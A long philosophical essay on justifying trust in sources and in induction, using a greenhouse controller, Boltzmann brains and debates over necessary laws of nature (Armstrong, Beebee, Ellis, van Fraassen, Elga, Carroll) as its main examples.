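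A source's output can still be evidence about the source. If the needle swings from full to empty and back within a minute, Roxanne has good reason to think the gauge is broken, because petrol levels don't change like that. A steady needle is therefore slightly reassuring, since it could have swung. By contrast, no possible result of her bootstrapped comparison would have counted against the gauge.

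### Trust that comes before the evidence

An externalist can reply that a person can learn from a source without showing that it is reliable. The Cambridge philosopher Hugh Mellor defended this position for observation and induction in 1988. He held that a belief is warranted when the way a person acquired it gives it a high chance of being true. If light from a green frog causes someone with good eyes to believe that the frog is green, her belief is warranted even if she has never heard of colour-blindness.

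If we also required her to know that she has this warrant, she would need evidence that she isn't colour-blind, perhaps from a test. She would then need evidence that the test works, but nobody could have checked the first such test without already knowing whether particular people were colour-blind. Mellor concluded that the requirement would leave us knowing almost nothing, and that meeting it wouldn't generally make our beliefs more likely to be true.

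Mellor treated induction in the same way. If it is a law that all tree frogs are green, people who generalise from the tree frogs they have seen will come to expect green ones, and they will be right. They don't need to know the law, and a law that gives each frog a high chance of being green would do almost as well. If there is no such law, there is no good habit for induction to miss. Mellor regarded the facts that supply the warrant as contingent, so his account doesn't need necessary laws. It does need real chances that explain the statistics, and a long run of coincidences would not be enough.

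This account explains how the controller's beliefs could be warranted, but it is less useful to an installer who must choose between two probes. A frog-watcher has only one pair of eyes, so knowing that they are good doesn't make her more accurate. If the installer knows which probe is better, he can fit that one, and every later reading is more likely to be right. The account also doesn't explain what is wrong with Roxanne's argument. She may well have a warrant for believing that the tank is full, but she still shouldn't use that belief to certify the gauge.

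No Feedback, a rule Jonathan Weisberg proposed in 2010, blocks this step. It says that someone who draws intermediate conclusions from her premises can't use them to support a further claim unless the premises already support that claim strongly enough by themselves. Roxanne's premises are the positions of the needle, which by themselves don't make it probable that the gauge is right. Her beliefs about the tank came from the needle, so they can't add any support. A dipstick reading would be a new premise, so the rule allows her to use it. For people who reason with plain beliefs, the rule gives the same results as the likelihood ratios, but it doesn't explain where Roxanne's initial 0.6 came from.

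James Pryor argued in 2000 that some trust needs no earlier support. If it looks to you as if there is a hand in front of you, you have some justification for believing there is one, without first needing a reason to think you aren't dreaming. Evidence that you are dreaming would remove that justification. If the same holds for the controller, a reading of 22.5 justifies believing that the air is at 22.5 °C unless there is evidence against the probe.

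Roger White raised an objection based on probability in 2006. Suppose the controller only has to determine whether the air is warm. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to warm air, which always produces a warm reading, 0.05 to cool air with a hidden heater that makes the probe read warm, and 0.45 to cool air with a cool reading. The probe then reads warm.

warm air: 0.5 ÷ 0.55 = 0.91

cool air and a hidden heater: 0.05 ÷ 0.55 = 0.09

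The heater hypothesis becomes more probable because it guaranteed the reading. The controller's confidence that this hypothesis is false therefore falls from 95 to 91 per cent, while its confidence that the air is warm rises from 50 to 91. Whatever the numbers, the first confidence falls as long as the heater hypothesis guarantees a reading that wasn't already certain. The controller's final confidence that the air is warm can never exceed its initial confidence that no heater was imitating warm air. White concludes that the justification for dismissing the heater hypothesis can't come from the reading and must exist before it.

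Pryor responds that ordinary probabilities poorly model someone who has no evidence either way. That may be right about people, but a controller that calculates with probabilities must have the 0.95 before its first reading arrives, so that number has to come from something other than the readings.

Crispin Wright accepts that this kind of trust has to come first, but denies that it needs evidence. Every inquiry takes something for granted. He argued in 2004 that we are entitled to trust such a presupposition if we have no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to check it would depend on further presuppositions that are no more secure.

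These conditions exclude the petrol gauge, because a dipstick is more secure. They also exclude the hidden heater if the controller has a motor to move its probes. They cover the sceptical doubt about a simulator, since any check would use the same inputs. So Wright's entitlement applies roughly where useful testing is no longer possible. But it is a permission to go on, and a controller inside a simulation would have it too. Wright also discusses a worry he calls leaching. If we merely take it on trust that the probes aren't in a simulation, it is hard to see how we could do more than take the air temperature on trust too.

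### A track record that could have gone wrong

Developers usually test a learned model more fairly than Roxanne tested her gauge. They train it on part of the data and compare its predictions with the part they held back. The model can fail this test, so passing it is some evidence that its predictions are reliable.

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that even a good record of this kind doesn't by itself justify believing that a deep learning model (a large neural network trained on data) is reliable. The test data come from the same source as the training data, and models with equally good test results can behave very differently in use. In many fields, extreme events are also common enough to matter but too varied for any test set to cover. Scientists who use a mercury thermometer can appeal to the physical process behind it, but they usually can't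 interpret a neural network's process well enough to tell where it will fail. Duede thinks they can still be justified in relying on such models, but not by the record alone.

In the greenhouse, a test on held-back readings also wouldn't expose a heater that had been warming the probes all along.

### Using a rule to support itself

Hume's argument implies that the controller's record of good predictions can support its method only if we use that same method to reason from the record. *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (Evans and Thébault 2020) sets out a distinction that James van Cleve and David Papineau have used to defend arguments of this kind. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is also one of its premises. It is rule-circular if it uses a rule of inference to reach a conclusion about that rule, such as that it is reliable. Defending induction by its record is only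 rule-circular, because the argument doesn't need "induction will go on working" as a premise.

On this defence, rule circularity is acceptable as long as using the rule doesn't guarantee a favourable result. Induction seems to meet this condition, because if most of the controller's predictions had failed, the same method would have predicted more failures. Van Cleve and Papineau combine this defence with externalism. If induction is in fact reliable, someone who applies it to its own record gets a justified belief that induction is reliable, without having to know this beforehand.

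But a terrible rule can also support itself, as Wesley Salmon pointed out in the 1950s. Counter-induction, for example, is the rule of expecting the opposite of what has usually happened. In an orderly world, people who follow it are nearly always wrong. Yet when they apply it to its own record of failure, they expect it to succeed. The table compares counter-induction with induction.

| What has happened so far | Record of induction | What induction predicts for itself | Record of counter-induction | What counter-induction predicts for itself |
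|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns have usually continued | Mostly right | Success | Mostly wrong | Success |
| Patterns have usually broken | Mostly wrong | Failure | Mostly right | Failure |

Induction and counter-induction can both produce unfavourable results when used to assess themselves, so requiring that a favourable result not be guaranteed doesn't distinguish between them. Evans and Thébault argue that inductive arguments can't be viciously rule-circular because they never guarantee their conclusions, but counter-inductive arguments don't guarantee theirs either.

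The table shows that induction, applied to its own record, predicts that its future performance will match that record, while counter-induction predicts the reverse for itself. This difference is decisive only if there is a reason to expect a rule's future performance to match its record. Mellor would answer that the laws of the actual world favour one rule, whether or not anyone knows it. If he is right, the inductivist is justified and the counter-inductivist isn't, but neither has an argument that would persuade the other.

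Evans and Thébault address people who accept some inductive arguments and doubt others, not those who reject induction altogether. Suppose someone expects patterns to continue over time but doubts that distant places resemble nearby ones. When people have observed distant places, they have regularly found that they resemble nearby ones, so by her own principle she should expect the same next time. Evans and Thébault call this inductive triangulation. An astronomer who wonders whether Galileo's telescope was faulty can similarly test it on other objects in the sky.

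Scientists constantly settle arguments this way, and the greenhouse's installer could too. But each induction depends on another for support, and Evans and Thébault concede that it isn't clear how this regress would end. They define a doubt as unreasonable, in a scientific context, if no further inductive reasoning could reduce it. That definition makes Hume's doubt unreasonable without answering it.

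### Reflecting with the mind one has

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, defends a kind of circularity in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. He first concedes that the rules of probability don't solve the problem of induction, because the same evidence can support different predictions under different priors. Suppose you draw nine balls from an urn and get three red and six white. If the maker of the urn chose the proportion of red at random, the probability that the next ball is red is (3 + 1) ÷ (9 + 2), or 4/11. If the urn started with ten balls of each colour, seven of the remaining eleven are red and the probability is 7/11. Yudkowsky also imagines creatures whose prior makes an event less likely the more often it happens. They defend keeping this prior on the grounds that it has never worked before, which by their reasoning makes it more likely to work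 next time.

He responds by treating "Should I trust my own reasoning?" as an ordinary question and answering it with the best reasoning available, since there is nothing else to answer it with. Even someone who handed the question to a computer would be using their own judgement in trusting the computer.

Yudkowsky uses an example to show that a belief can support itself without being justified. One sentence on a sheet of paper is that everything on the sheet is true, and another is that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. If someone believes both sentences, they still have no explanation of how the ink could have come to match the atom. But a person who reflects on her own mind can explain how it might have come to work, because natural selection would have eliminated animals that predicted very badly.

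That explanation depends on biology, which depends on induction, as Yudkowsky accepts. But the test gives a consistent counter-inductivist no reason to change his mind. He can agree that creatures like him have always died young and conclude that they will flourish from now on. Yudkowsky holds that an argument has to be addressed to a mind that already reasons in some way, and that no argument would persuade a rock. That seems right, but it means that reflection helps only people who started with roughly the right methods.

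Yudkowsky explains in *My Kind of Reflection* that he came to this view while trying to work out how to build an AI that rewrites its own code. Such a system might consider replacing the part of itself that does induction, and he thinks it should judge the replacement by experience, as it would anything else. He argues that if we wouldn't want the AI to give up induction, we shouldn't call induction unjustifiable.

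Yudkowsky also says the system may use induction to answer "Does induction work?", because it needs the answer to decide what to expect next. But he says "because induction works" does not answer "Why does induction work?" He also does not count consistency alone as support. If someone draws a map of a city from imagination and makes four copies, all five maps will be wrong even though they agree.

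He admits that he hasn't formalised the difference between acceptable reflection and circular logic. This is a serious gap for an engineer, since a self-modifying system would need a check that rejects Roxanne's argument and accepts acceptable reflection. The engineer can use likelihood ratios to reject any comparison that would come out the same whether or not the source is accurate, but not to choose between the inductive prior and the perverse one, because each prior comes with its own ratios.

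Alex Flint accepts empirical methods and agrees that they support one another. He objects that they don't explain why we should start from them, because their past success is evidence for them only to someone who already expects what has worked to keep working. Flint shares our confidence in these methods but concludes that it must rest on something other than their record.

Yudkowsky could fairly answer that nobody chooses a first method from outside all methods. The controller didn't choose its update rule, which was installed before it arrived. But its builder did, and will defend the choice with examples of controllers that worked. Flint can then ask the builder the same question.

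### Boltzmann brains

The arguments so far make it too easy to conclude that a source or method is reliable. Cosmologists have faced the opposite problem, in which a theory fits the evidence well but seems to imply that the evidence is worthless.

If ΛCDM, the standard model of cosmology, holds for all time, the universe will last forever and never become completely cold. Maggiani's *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains* gives its final temperature as about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. At any temperature above absolute zero, particles occasionally fall into an orderly arrangement by chance. An arrangement as complex as a brain would be extremely rare, but in unlimited time any number of them would form. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains, after Ludwig Boltzmann. Each would exist for a moment, with apparent memories of a life that never happened.

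Don Page (2017) explains in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* that ordinary observers can exist only for a limited period, while Boltzmann brains can go on forming for far longer. Boltzmann brains could therefore vastly outnumber ordinary observers, even among those who have exactly your present experience. If they do, and all you know is that you are one of the observers with this experience, you are probably a Boltzmann brain.

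The physicist Sean Carroll explains in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) why looking around can't show that you aren't a chance fluctuation. Having arms and legs and sitting in an office doesn't settle it, because chance can produce an office too. Nor does looking through a telescope at the radiation left over from the Big Bang and finding it still there a second later. Radiation produced by a chance fluctuation would almost certainly have vanished by the second look, but by then the first look is only a memory, and nearly all observers who seem to remember looking twice would be fluctuations too. Trusting this check repeats Roxanne's mistake, because it depends on the memories that are in doubt.

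Many cosmologists argue that we would be Boltzmann brains in such a universe, and that since we aren't, we don't live in one. Carroll rejects this argument because we have no evidence that we aren't Boltzmann brains. He also doubts that we can reason as if we were typical of all observers. Suppose there is an even chance that Jupiter's atmosphere has produced a trillion intelligent creatures. If it has, a typical observer in the solar system lives on Jupiter. Since we are human, this reasoning would let us conclude that the chance that these creatures exist is below 1 per cent, without ever looking for them.

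Carroll argues that if you accept that you are a fluctuation, you must also accept that your knowledge of physics came about by chance, along with the cosmological theory that led you to this conclusion. You would then have no reason to trust any of it, so you can't both believe that you live in a universe dominated by fluctuations and think that you have good grounds for believing it. Carroll calls theories in which fluctuations dominate cognitively unstable, a term he borrows from the philosopher David Albert. He recommends giving these theories as a whole a prior of zero or nearly zero, "if only on pragmatic grounds".

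### Is there really an instability?

A source can provide good evidence that it is broken, as a petrol gauge does when it swings wildly, and we can draw that conclusion without trusting the source.

*Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* (Elga 2025) uses the same idea against Carroll. In its example, you swallow a pill from a bottle you think contains aspirin, and then read the label. It describes a drug called Labelscramble, which makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If you believe the label, you have taken a drug that makes your reading of labels worthless. If you don't believe it, you have no reason to distrust your eyes, so you ought to believe it.

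Elga shows that this apparent loop ends once you ask how probable your experience was on each hypothesis. Suppose you were certain beforehand that the bottle was correctly labelled, that no other hallucinogen was around and that your eyes were otherwise perfect. You could then have had this experience only if you had taken Labelscramble, so you can be sure that you did. That conclusion relies on what you knew beforehand about the bottle and your eyes, so it doesn't depend on your being able to read the label now.

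Now suppose that fifty equally likely things could have gone wrong, such as other drugs, a printing error or an eye disease, and that each was equally likely to produce this experience. You should then be confident that something is wrong, but only about 2 per cent confident that it is Labelscramble.

In Elga's last version, mislabeled bottles always carry the name of a real drug, while Labelscramble makes people see a hundred random characters. Random characters are nearly always gibberish, so being able to read the label is almost decisive evidence that you have not taken Labelscramble.

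Boltzmann brains may resemble this last version. Chance could give a brain almost any experience, but very few would be as orderly as yours. An orderly experience is much more probable for a human being in a small universe without Boltzmann brains than for a Boltzmann brain in a large one. Elga takes this point from Page and from Sinan Dogramaci and Miriam Schoenfield. It implies that you should think the universe is small, even though the astronomical evidence seems to favour a large one. If that evidence became strong enough to outweigh the orderliness of your experience, other strange hypotheses, such as madness or a vast conspiracy, would become serious competitors, and you should still doubt that you were a Boltzmann brain. Your beliefs don't undermine themselves in any of these cases.

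Page likewise thinks that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough and finds it disturbing to add a special principle for unstable theories. But this reasoning depends on how we count observers. Elga's calculation compares the proportions of observers who have your experience, so the number of Boltzmann brains doesn't matter. Some philosophers instead give a universe more weight the more observers it contains, which would favour the large universe enormously. Elga acknowledges that the right method is unsettled.

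Memory poses another problem, because Bayesian updating assumes that you remember your evidence. Maggiani describes a remedy from an earlier draft of Elga's paper. When a faculty is in doubt, you should update on the fact that it produced a certain output, without assuming that the output is true. The controller would update on "the log contains 22.5" instead of "the air was 22.5 °C", just as a careful Roxanne would with her gauge.

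### Other ways out

Maggiani thinks we don't have to accept what ΛCDM implies about the extremely distant future. Physicists rely on quantum field theory even though they know it breaks down at very short distances. He suggests that ΛCDM is likewise accurate within a certain range, and that the times at which Boltzmann brains would dominate lie outside it. This seems sensible, and ΛCDM keeps all its successes. But it wouldn't help if physicists confirmed a deeper theory that holds at those times and also predicts Boltzmann brains.

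Two works from 2026 propose solutions meant to hold whatever the universe is like. One of them, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, compares the problem to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show roughly that no learner does better than any other when we average over every possible world. On this view, a reasoner with no initial preference among hypotheses would have to conclude that it was probably a Boltzmann brain, even in a universe that contained none. The paper proposes a universal inductive prior, which favours data that a short computer program could generate. Its appendix on Boltzmann brains cites results by Marcus Hutter and Markus Müller, according to which observers with this prior will regard themselves as ordinary and make ordinary predictions, even if they know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains. If so, we have no reason to reject a cosmological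 theory for predicting Boltzmann brains. But the argument depends entirely on the prior, which itself needs a defence.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a view on which it is a mistake to ask whether you are an ordinary observer or a Boltzmann brain. On this view, you are a state of information, *x*, that both kinds of observer embody, and you can instead ask which data, *y*, will come next. The Boltzmann problem then becomes one of predicting whether things will continue as usual or everything will start to disintegrate. This would suit an agent that only had to predict its next reading. The controller also has to determine whether its log describes a real greenhouse, and the probability of *y* given *x* doesn't settle that.

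### False, or only impossible to believe with good reason?

Carroll accepts that a cognitively unstable theory might be true. He thinks we should still give it almost no credence, because it would be unreasonable to put much credence in a theory that implies we have no right to put much credence in anything. Moving from this to a prior of zero is doubtful, because a low prior is a judgement that a theory is probably false, and instability shows only that nobody could have good grounds for believing it.

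Maggiani reports two objections that show the difference. In one, Matthew Kotzen imagines conspirators who control all your evidence, including any evidence about themselves. You could never have good evidence that such conspirators exist, but the hypothesis might still be plausible enough to deserve more than a negligible probability.

The other objection comes from Elga. Suppose we build a machine that will create an enormous number of simulated people with false beliefs, but only if its sensors detect a nuclear war. Under Carroll's rule, we should give almost no probability to a world in which misled observers outnumber the rest. Once the machine is ready, we should therefore be almost certain that there will be no nuclear war. The only alternative is that something will always stop us from building the machine. Neither is believable, because the chance of a war depends on governments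 and weapons, not on what a war would imply about our beliefs.

Suppose a power surge might have filled the greenhouse controller's log with random numbers. This is easy to rule out. If each random number had a one in ten chance of looking plausible for its time of day, the chance that all 26,000 would look plausible would be 1 in 10^26,000. But if a technician had restored the log from another greenhouse's backup, the log would be orderly and still worthless as a record of this greenhouse. Anything the controller had learned from that log about how often technicians restore the wrong file would also be worthless.

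If the controller used the log to conclude that the log was the wrong one, it would undermine its own grounds, so it shouldn't reach the belief that way. But this gives it no reason to think that the technician picked the right file. Technicians sometimes pick the wrong one, and the controller's difficulty in inferring this mistake doesn't make it less likely. To rule the mistake out, the controller needs evidence that would be different if it had happened, such as a week of new readings, which the wrong log would predict badly. The builder can check the file name instead.

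## Would necessary laws make the trust better founded?

The controller's log can't justify the method the controller uses to draw inferences from it. Necessitarians hope to avoid this problem with the argument from explanation, in which they claim that a long regularity needs a law to produce it.

Mercury is a convenient example, since people have long used its expansion to measure temperature. Applied to mercury, the argument runs as follows.

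1. Every sample of mercury that anyone has observed being warmed has expanded.
2. If nothing made mercury expand, this would be an immense coincidence.
3. The best explanation is a law of nature that makes warmed mercury expand.
4. It is rational to believe the best explanation of what we have observed.
5. Such a law covers all warmed mercury, including samples nobody has observed.
6. So the next sample will expand too.

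Suppose "nothing made it expand" means that each warmed sample expands or shrinks by chance, with equal probability. Then the probability of a thousand expansions in a row is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹.

The philosopher David Armstrong gave the best-known version of this argument in 1983. Hume had attacked the direct step from observed cases to unobserved ones. Armstrong instead infers a law from the observed cases, because it explains them best, and then deduces the unobserved cases from the law. He thought a Humean couldn't infer the law this way, because for a Humean the law is only the fact that all samples expand. That fact consists of the observed expansions, which can't explain themselves, and the unobserved ones, which don't explain the observed ones either.

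Beebee (2011), in *Necessary connections and the problem of induction*, replies that Humeans can explain most regularities as scientists do, by fitting them into wider ones. To explain why emus don't fly, a Humean can cite the wing size a bird of that weight would need. Humeans lack an explanation only for the most fundamental regularities. Beebee thinks the argument fails even if necessity would explain those.

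### What would make mercury expand?

Necessitarians disagree about what the necessity is. Armstrong, Fred Dretske and Michael Tooley thought that a law is a relation between universals, which are properties that many things can share. On their view, being warmed mercury necessitates expanding, and this relation guarantees that each sample expands. But the relation is contingent. Psillos (2017) explains in *Induction and Natural Necessities* that it doesn't follow from what the two properties are like, so a world could have had the same properties without it.

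Brian Ellis, another Australian philosopher, held a stronger view. He thought natural kinds have essences that include dispositions to behave in certain ways. Electrons are by nature disposed to repel one another, so a particle without that disposition wouldn't be an electron. If expanding when warmed is part of mercury's essence in the same way, mercury expands when warmed in every possible world that contains it.

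The British philosopher John Foster published his version of the argument at about the same time as Armstrong, using gravity as his example, and contrasted it with extrapolating from past cases. He later rejected both accounts above and argued in *The Divine Lawmaker* (2004) that laws express the intentions of a divine lawgiver.

### Necessary so far

Beebee's objection concerns what the law has to explain. Nobody can yet ask for an explanation of why mercury *always* expands, because whether it always will is the question at issue. The only established fact is that observed samples have expanded up to now. Two hypotheses explain that fact:

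- Warming and expansion are necessarily connected at all times.
- Warming and expansion have been necessarily connected so far.

Only a necessary connection that holds at all times implies anything about tomorrow. Armstrong needs such a connection to explain the record better than one that has held so far, and Beebee sees no reason to think that it does. Even if it best explains past and future regularities together, it need not best explain the past ones alone. If the record supports only a connection that has held so far, concluding that it holds at all times requires an inference from the past to the future, which is what the argument was meant to justify.

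A calculation makes the problem easier to see. Beebee's second hypothesis leaves the future open, so it is true both if the connection lasts for ever and if it ends tonight. An agent that has to make a prediction needs to divide its confidence between these possibilities. Suppose that it starts with a probability of 0.8 for chance, 0.1 for a permanent necessity and 0.1 for a necessity that lasts until today, the thousandth day. Both necessities guarantee the whole record. Multiplying each prior by the probability of a thousand expansions gives:

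chance: 0.8 × 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, or practically 0

permanent necessity: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

necessity until today: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

Dividing by the total of 0.2 leaves the two necessities at 0.5 each. The record has eliminated chance and made Beebee's "so far" hypothesis practically certain, but it hasn't changed the ratio between the two necessities. If samples go back to expanding half the time once a necessity lapses, the probability that tomorrow's sample expands is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the agent had started with 0.19 for the permanent necessity and 0.01 for the expiring one, it would have ended at 0.95 and 0.05, and its prediction would have been 0.975. The extra confidence comes entirely from the agent's prior against a break today.

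Waiting a day doesn't solve the problem, because an expansion tomorrow would count against the hypothesis that the necessity ended today, but not against the hypothesis that it ends tomorrow.

Now add the same two patterns without any necessity behind them, and divide the 0.2 equally among four hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Before the record | After 1,000 expansions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.80 | practically 0 |
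| Always expands, by necessity | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Always expands, without necessity | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Expands until today, by necessity | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Expands until today, without necessity | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The prediction for tomorrow is again 0.75. If the agent learned for certain that a necessity had governed events so far, it would cross out two of the rows, but its prediction would still be 0.75.

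### Can a necessity expire?

Armstrong would have objected that the fourth hypothesis in the table, a necessary connection that ends tonight, is confused. He held that a universal is exactly the same thing wherever and whenever it has instances, so two universals can't stand in a relation at one time and not at another.

Beebee answers that on Armstrong's own account nothing in the two universals keeps them together. She imagines a God who glues two universals together for a few billion years and then removes the glue. The universals stay as they were, and only the relation between them ends. Beebee is willing to give up the word "necessity" if a critic insists that it can't apply to a relation that can lapse. We can then define another relation that guarantees expansion only before a certain date, and we still have to ask which of the two relations mercury has been subject to.

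Beebee also argues that Armstrong's own theory permits laws that expire. He allowed for "cosmic epochs" with different laws, where a law applies to a property as it occurs in one period. He also allowed for laws that hold unless some other factor interferes, and Beebee sees no reason a sceptic would accept for denying that the passing of a date could be such a factor.

Psillos gives the real example of smallpox, which used to be linked to death and no longer is, although neither property has changed. The example is weak because vaccination worked through biological laws that were the same before and after it, so a defender of Armstrong can say that no fundamental law lapsed. Beebee's argument is better because it relies only on the contingency that Armstrong himself accepted.

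Even if Armstrong were right, the gain would be small. Ruling out the expiring necessity leaves three hypotheses at one third each and raises the prediction for tomorrow from 0.75 to about 0.83. The agent would still have to consider the possibility that the pattern simply stops.

Ellis seems better placed, since on his view mercury that didn't expand wouldn't be mercury. But the agent then has to know that the liquid in front of it is mercury and will still be mercury tomorrow. In Beebee's example, all the white, salty crystals from her salt cellar have dissolved in water so far because they were salt, but it doesn't follow that the next spoonful is salt. Jadeite and nephrite look so alike that people call both jade, though a chemist can tell them apart.

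Ellis's theory also allows every electron to be replaced tomorrow by a particle of some new kind with other dispositions. This could happen even if an electron is essentially an electron and can't turn into anything else. Beebee points out that a person is essentially a person too, yet he can die and leave a corpse in his place. So we can infer from the essence of electrons what any future electron will do, but not whether there will be any.

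A further difficulty is how anyone discovers an essence. As Psillos argues, scientists can't learn that expansion is essential to mercury by generalising from samples if that knowledge is supposed to justify generalising from samples. Ellis conceded that a solution to the problem of induction "must ultimately be epistemological". Howard Sankey tried to help by arguing that natural kinds with essences best explain the success of science. Psillos accepts that this success may show that there are natural kinds, but kinds could be stable clusters of properties that happen to go together, without essences.

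Foster's lawgiver could at least have a reason to keep a law in force. But we can infer from the record only what the lawgiver has intended so far, and the bored God in Beebee's example has produced the same record.

### Is an expiring law arbitrary?

Foster had a different reply, which most people will find more natural. He argued that even if a law could stop holding at a particular moment, it would be more puzzling than one that always holds, because there would be no obvious reason for it to stop at that moment. Eduardo Castro argued similarly in 2014 that one timeless connection unifies what would otherwise be a separate time-limited connection for every date.

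Beebee responds that her rival hypothesis is only that the connection has held so far, with no mention of a date. Suppose you draw a red ball from a bag, and the explanation is that all the balls in it are red. This could be true in many ways, since the balls could be different shades, but that doesn't make it a worse explanation, and listing the shades wouldn't improve it. Psillos makes much the same point against Castro, suggesting that we can suppose one breakable connection that hasn't broken yet instead of a separate connection for every date.

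This is a good defence of "so far" as an explanation, but it doesn't help an agent that has to act tomorrow, because the agent must still distribute its confidence over the ways "so far" could be true. Here Foster's complaint has some force. The earlier calculation put a probability of 0.1 on a break at one particular date, which nobody would have singled out in advance and which happened to be the day the agent was making its prediction.

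Suppose the agent instead divides the 0.1 equally among 10,000 possible final days, so that each gets 0.00001. After a thousand expansions, the probabilities of the remaining final days total about 0.09, against 0.1 for the permanent necessity. The agent is still very unsure whether the law is permanent, but the probability that tomorrow's sample fails to expand is only about 1 in 19,000.

Humeans can give exactly the same reply. A regularity that stops on a particular day is as arbitrary as a law that does, and the arithmetic is unchanged if we delete the word "necessity" from every hypothesis. If simplicity is a reason to expect a pattern without a cut-off date, it is a reason to expect one whether or not anything enforces the pattern. The sceptic will ask why simplicity should be a guide to the truth, and neither side can answer by mentioning necessity. (How a learner should choose its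 priors is a separate problem.)

Foster could add that an expiring law would leave us without a satisfying explanation. Beebee replies that such a law seems puzzling because we already expect regularities to persist, and the sceptic is asking what entitles us to that expectation. She gives the same reply to the argument for preferring the timeless law because it makes more predictions. Scientists value predictive power, but the sceptic disputes whether we have grounds to believe a prediction.

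Some necessitarians make a more modest claim. Stephen Mumford, explaining Armstrong's view in 2007, writes that a believer in laws has a reason to expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones, while a believer in mere regularities has none. Beebee calls this a double standard. Someone who already believes in a timeless regularity can deduce that mercury will expand tomorrow just as well as someone who already believes in a timeless necessity. They are also in the same position when asked to justify those beliefs.

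Mellor's externalist account of induction doesn't need necessary laws. Psillos likewise thinks induction is reliable if the relevant properties occur together in the actual world.

### Would regularity without necessity be a coincidence?

The necessitarian's best response is to challenge the third row of the table. The objection is that a Humean cannot justify assigning 0.05 to the hypothesis that mercury always expands, but not by necessity. If nothing connects one day with the next, a thousand expansions are as improbable as a thousand heads in a row, so this hypothesis is part of "chance" and should disappear along with it.

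But "chance" in the table is the specific hypothesis that each sample has a probability of one half of expanding, whatever the others do. A Humean who denies necessary connections doesn't have to accept that hypothesis. To conclude that the pattern is extremely improbable because nothing compels it, one has to assume that all possible histories are equally probable. Exactly half of the histories that begin with a thousand expansions continue with another, so anyone who makes this assumption will give the next expansion a probability of one half, however long the record is. The pattern is therefore that improbable only on a prior that makes learning from experience impossible.

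Philosophers still disagree about this. Aldo Filomeno's *Are Non-Accidental Regularities a Cosmic Coincidence?* (2021) defends the objection. Critics dismiss it because it treats every possible history as equally probable, and Filomeno argues that recent work in epistemology supports this assumption. If he is right, the regularity of the world is a serious problem for Humeans. But it would not follow that necessary laws solve the problem of induction. A necessitarian who treated all possible laws as equally probable would have to include laws that eventually stop holding, and these far outnumber permanent ones.

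The French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux rejects the calculation. In *After Finitude* (2006), he argues that the laws of nature are contingent and could change at any moment for no reason. People usually reply that if the laws could change like this, they would change often, and since they don't, something must hold them in place. Meillassoux thinks this reply treats the universe as a die with a vast number of faces, which would be very unlikely to land the same way every time. Assigning such probabilities requires a complete set of possibilities. Georg Cantor proved that for any set there is a larger one, the set of all its subsets. Meillassoux concludes that we aren't entitled to assume that the possibilities form a complete set, and that without one we can't calculate that contingent laws would probably change often.

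Cantor's theorem alone doesn't show that no probabilities apply. Mathematicians routinely assign probabilities over infinite sets, and an agent that predicts one probe's next reading needs only a short list of outcomes. Even if Meillassoux is right, his argument only removes a reason to think that contingent laws would be unstable. It gives no reason to think that they will be stable, because if we can't calculate that a change is likely, we can't calculate that it is unlikely either. The argument therefore doesn't help an engineer decide whether to trust tomorrow's readings.

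Dretske gave another reason for thinking that only laws can connect past cases with future ones. Suppose you are certain a die is fair, and the first seven of ten throws land on one. The probability that all ten will be ones has risen from about 1 in 60 million to 1 in 216, but only because seven throws are over. The probability that the last three will be ones is still 1 in 216. Dretske concluded that positive instances don't really confirm a generalisation unless they support a hypothesis that both explains them and has implications for future cases. He thought a law could be such a hypothesis, unlike a mere regularity.

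Van Fraassen (1989), in *Laws and Symmetry*, agrees that some hypothesis has to connect observed cases to unobserved ones, but denies that it has to be a law. In his example, someone is about to show you ten coins, all from Peter's pocket or all from Paul's. Peter had ten dimes and fifty nickels, and Paul had sixty dimes. The first seven coins are dimes. The probability of drawing seven dimes at random from Peter's pocket is less than 1 in 3 million, so the coins almost certainly came from Paul's, and the last three are almost certainly dimes too. This inference depends on whose pocket the coins came from, and no law of nature requires Paul to carry dimes.

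The example assumes that dimes don't turn into nickels on the way out of a pocket, and a sceptic could question that. But it still disproves the claim that evidence can support conclusions about unobserved cases only through a law. The agent needs a hypothesis according to which the observed and unobserved cases have something in common, and enough initial confidence in that hypothesis.

### Does a necessary law explain anything?

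Van Fraassen doubts that necessity would explain the regularity, which the argument so far has assumed. He thinks every account of laws faces two problems. The identification problem is to identify the feature of the world that makes something a law. The inference problem is to show why it follows from the law that things happen accordingly. He argues that solving either problem tends to make the other worse.

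For Armstrong, a law is a relation between two universals. If we say only that warmed mercury expands whenever this relation holds, we have stated what the relation is supposed to do without saying what it is. If we pick out a specific relation, we need to explain why it would affect samples in a laboratory. Facts about two things don't automatically carry over to other things connected with them. If one person knows another, for example, it doesn't follow that all the first person's children are also the second's. As David Lewis pointed out, calling the relation "necessitation" doesn't explain how it could have this effect.

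Dretske compared laws of nature to the legal relations between government offices. Those relations constrain whoever holds the offices, and relations between properties might constrain objects in the same way. Van Fraassen replies that a legal code constrains officials because people continue to enforce it, and Dretske hasn't identified anything that does this for mercury. Armstrong accepted that we have to postulate necessitation and can't explain it. His position is consistent, but it weakens the argument from explanation, because it replaces the Humean's unexplained regularity with an unexplained relation that produces the regularity in an unexplained way.

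Lewis gave the most influential Humean account. He compares all the true theories of the world's entire history. Some are simple but leave out most of what happens, while others include every detail but are far too long. The best theories balance simplicity and strength, which is roughly the amount of information they contain. According to Lewis, the laws are the regularities that appear in all the best theories. "Everyone in this room is over thirty" is not a law even if it is true, but "Mercury expands when warmed" may be one, because it follows from a few principles that also cover many other substances.

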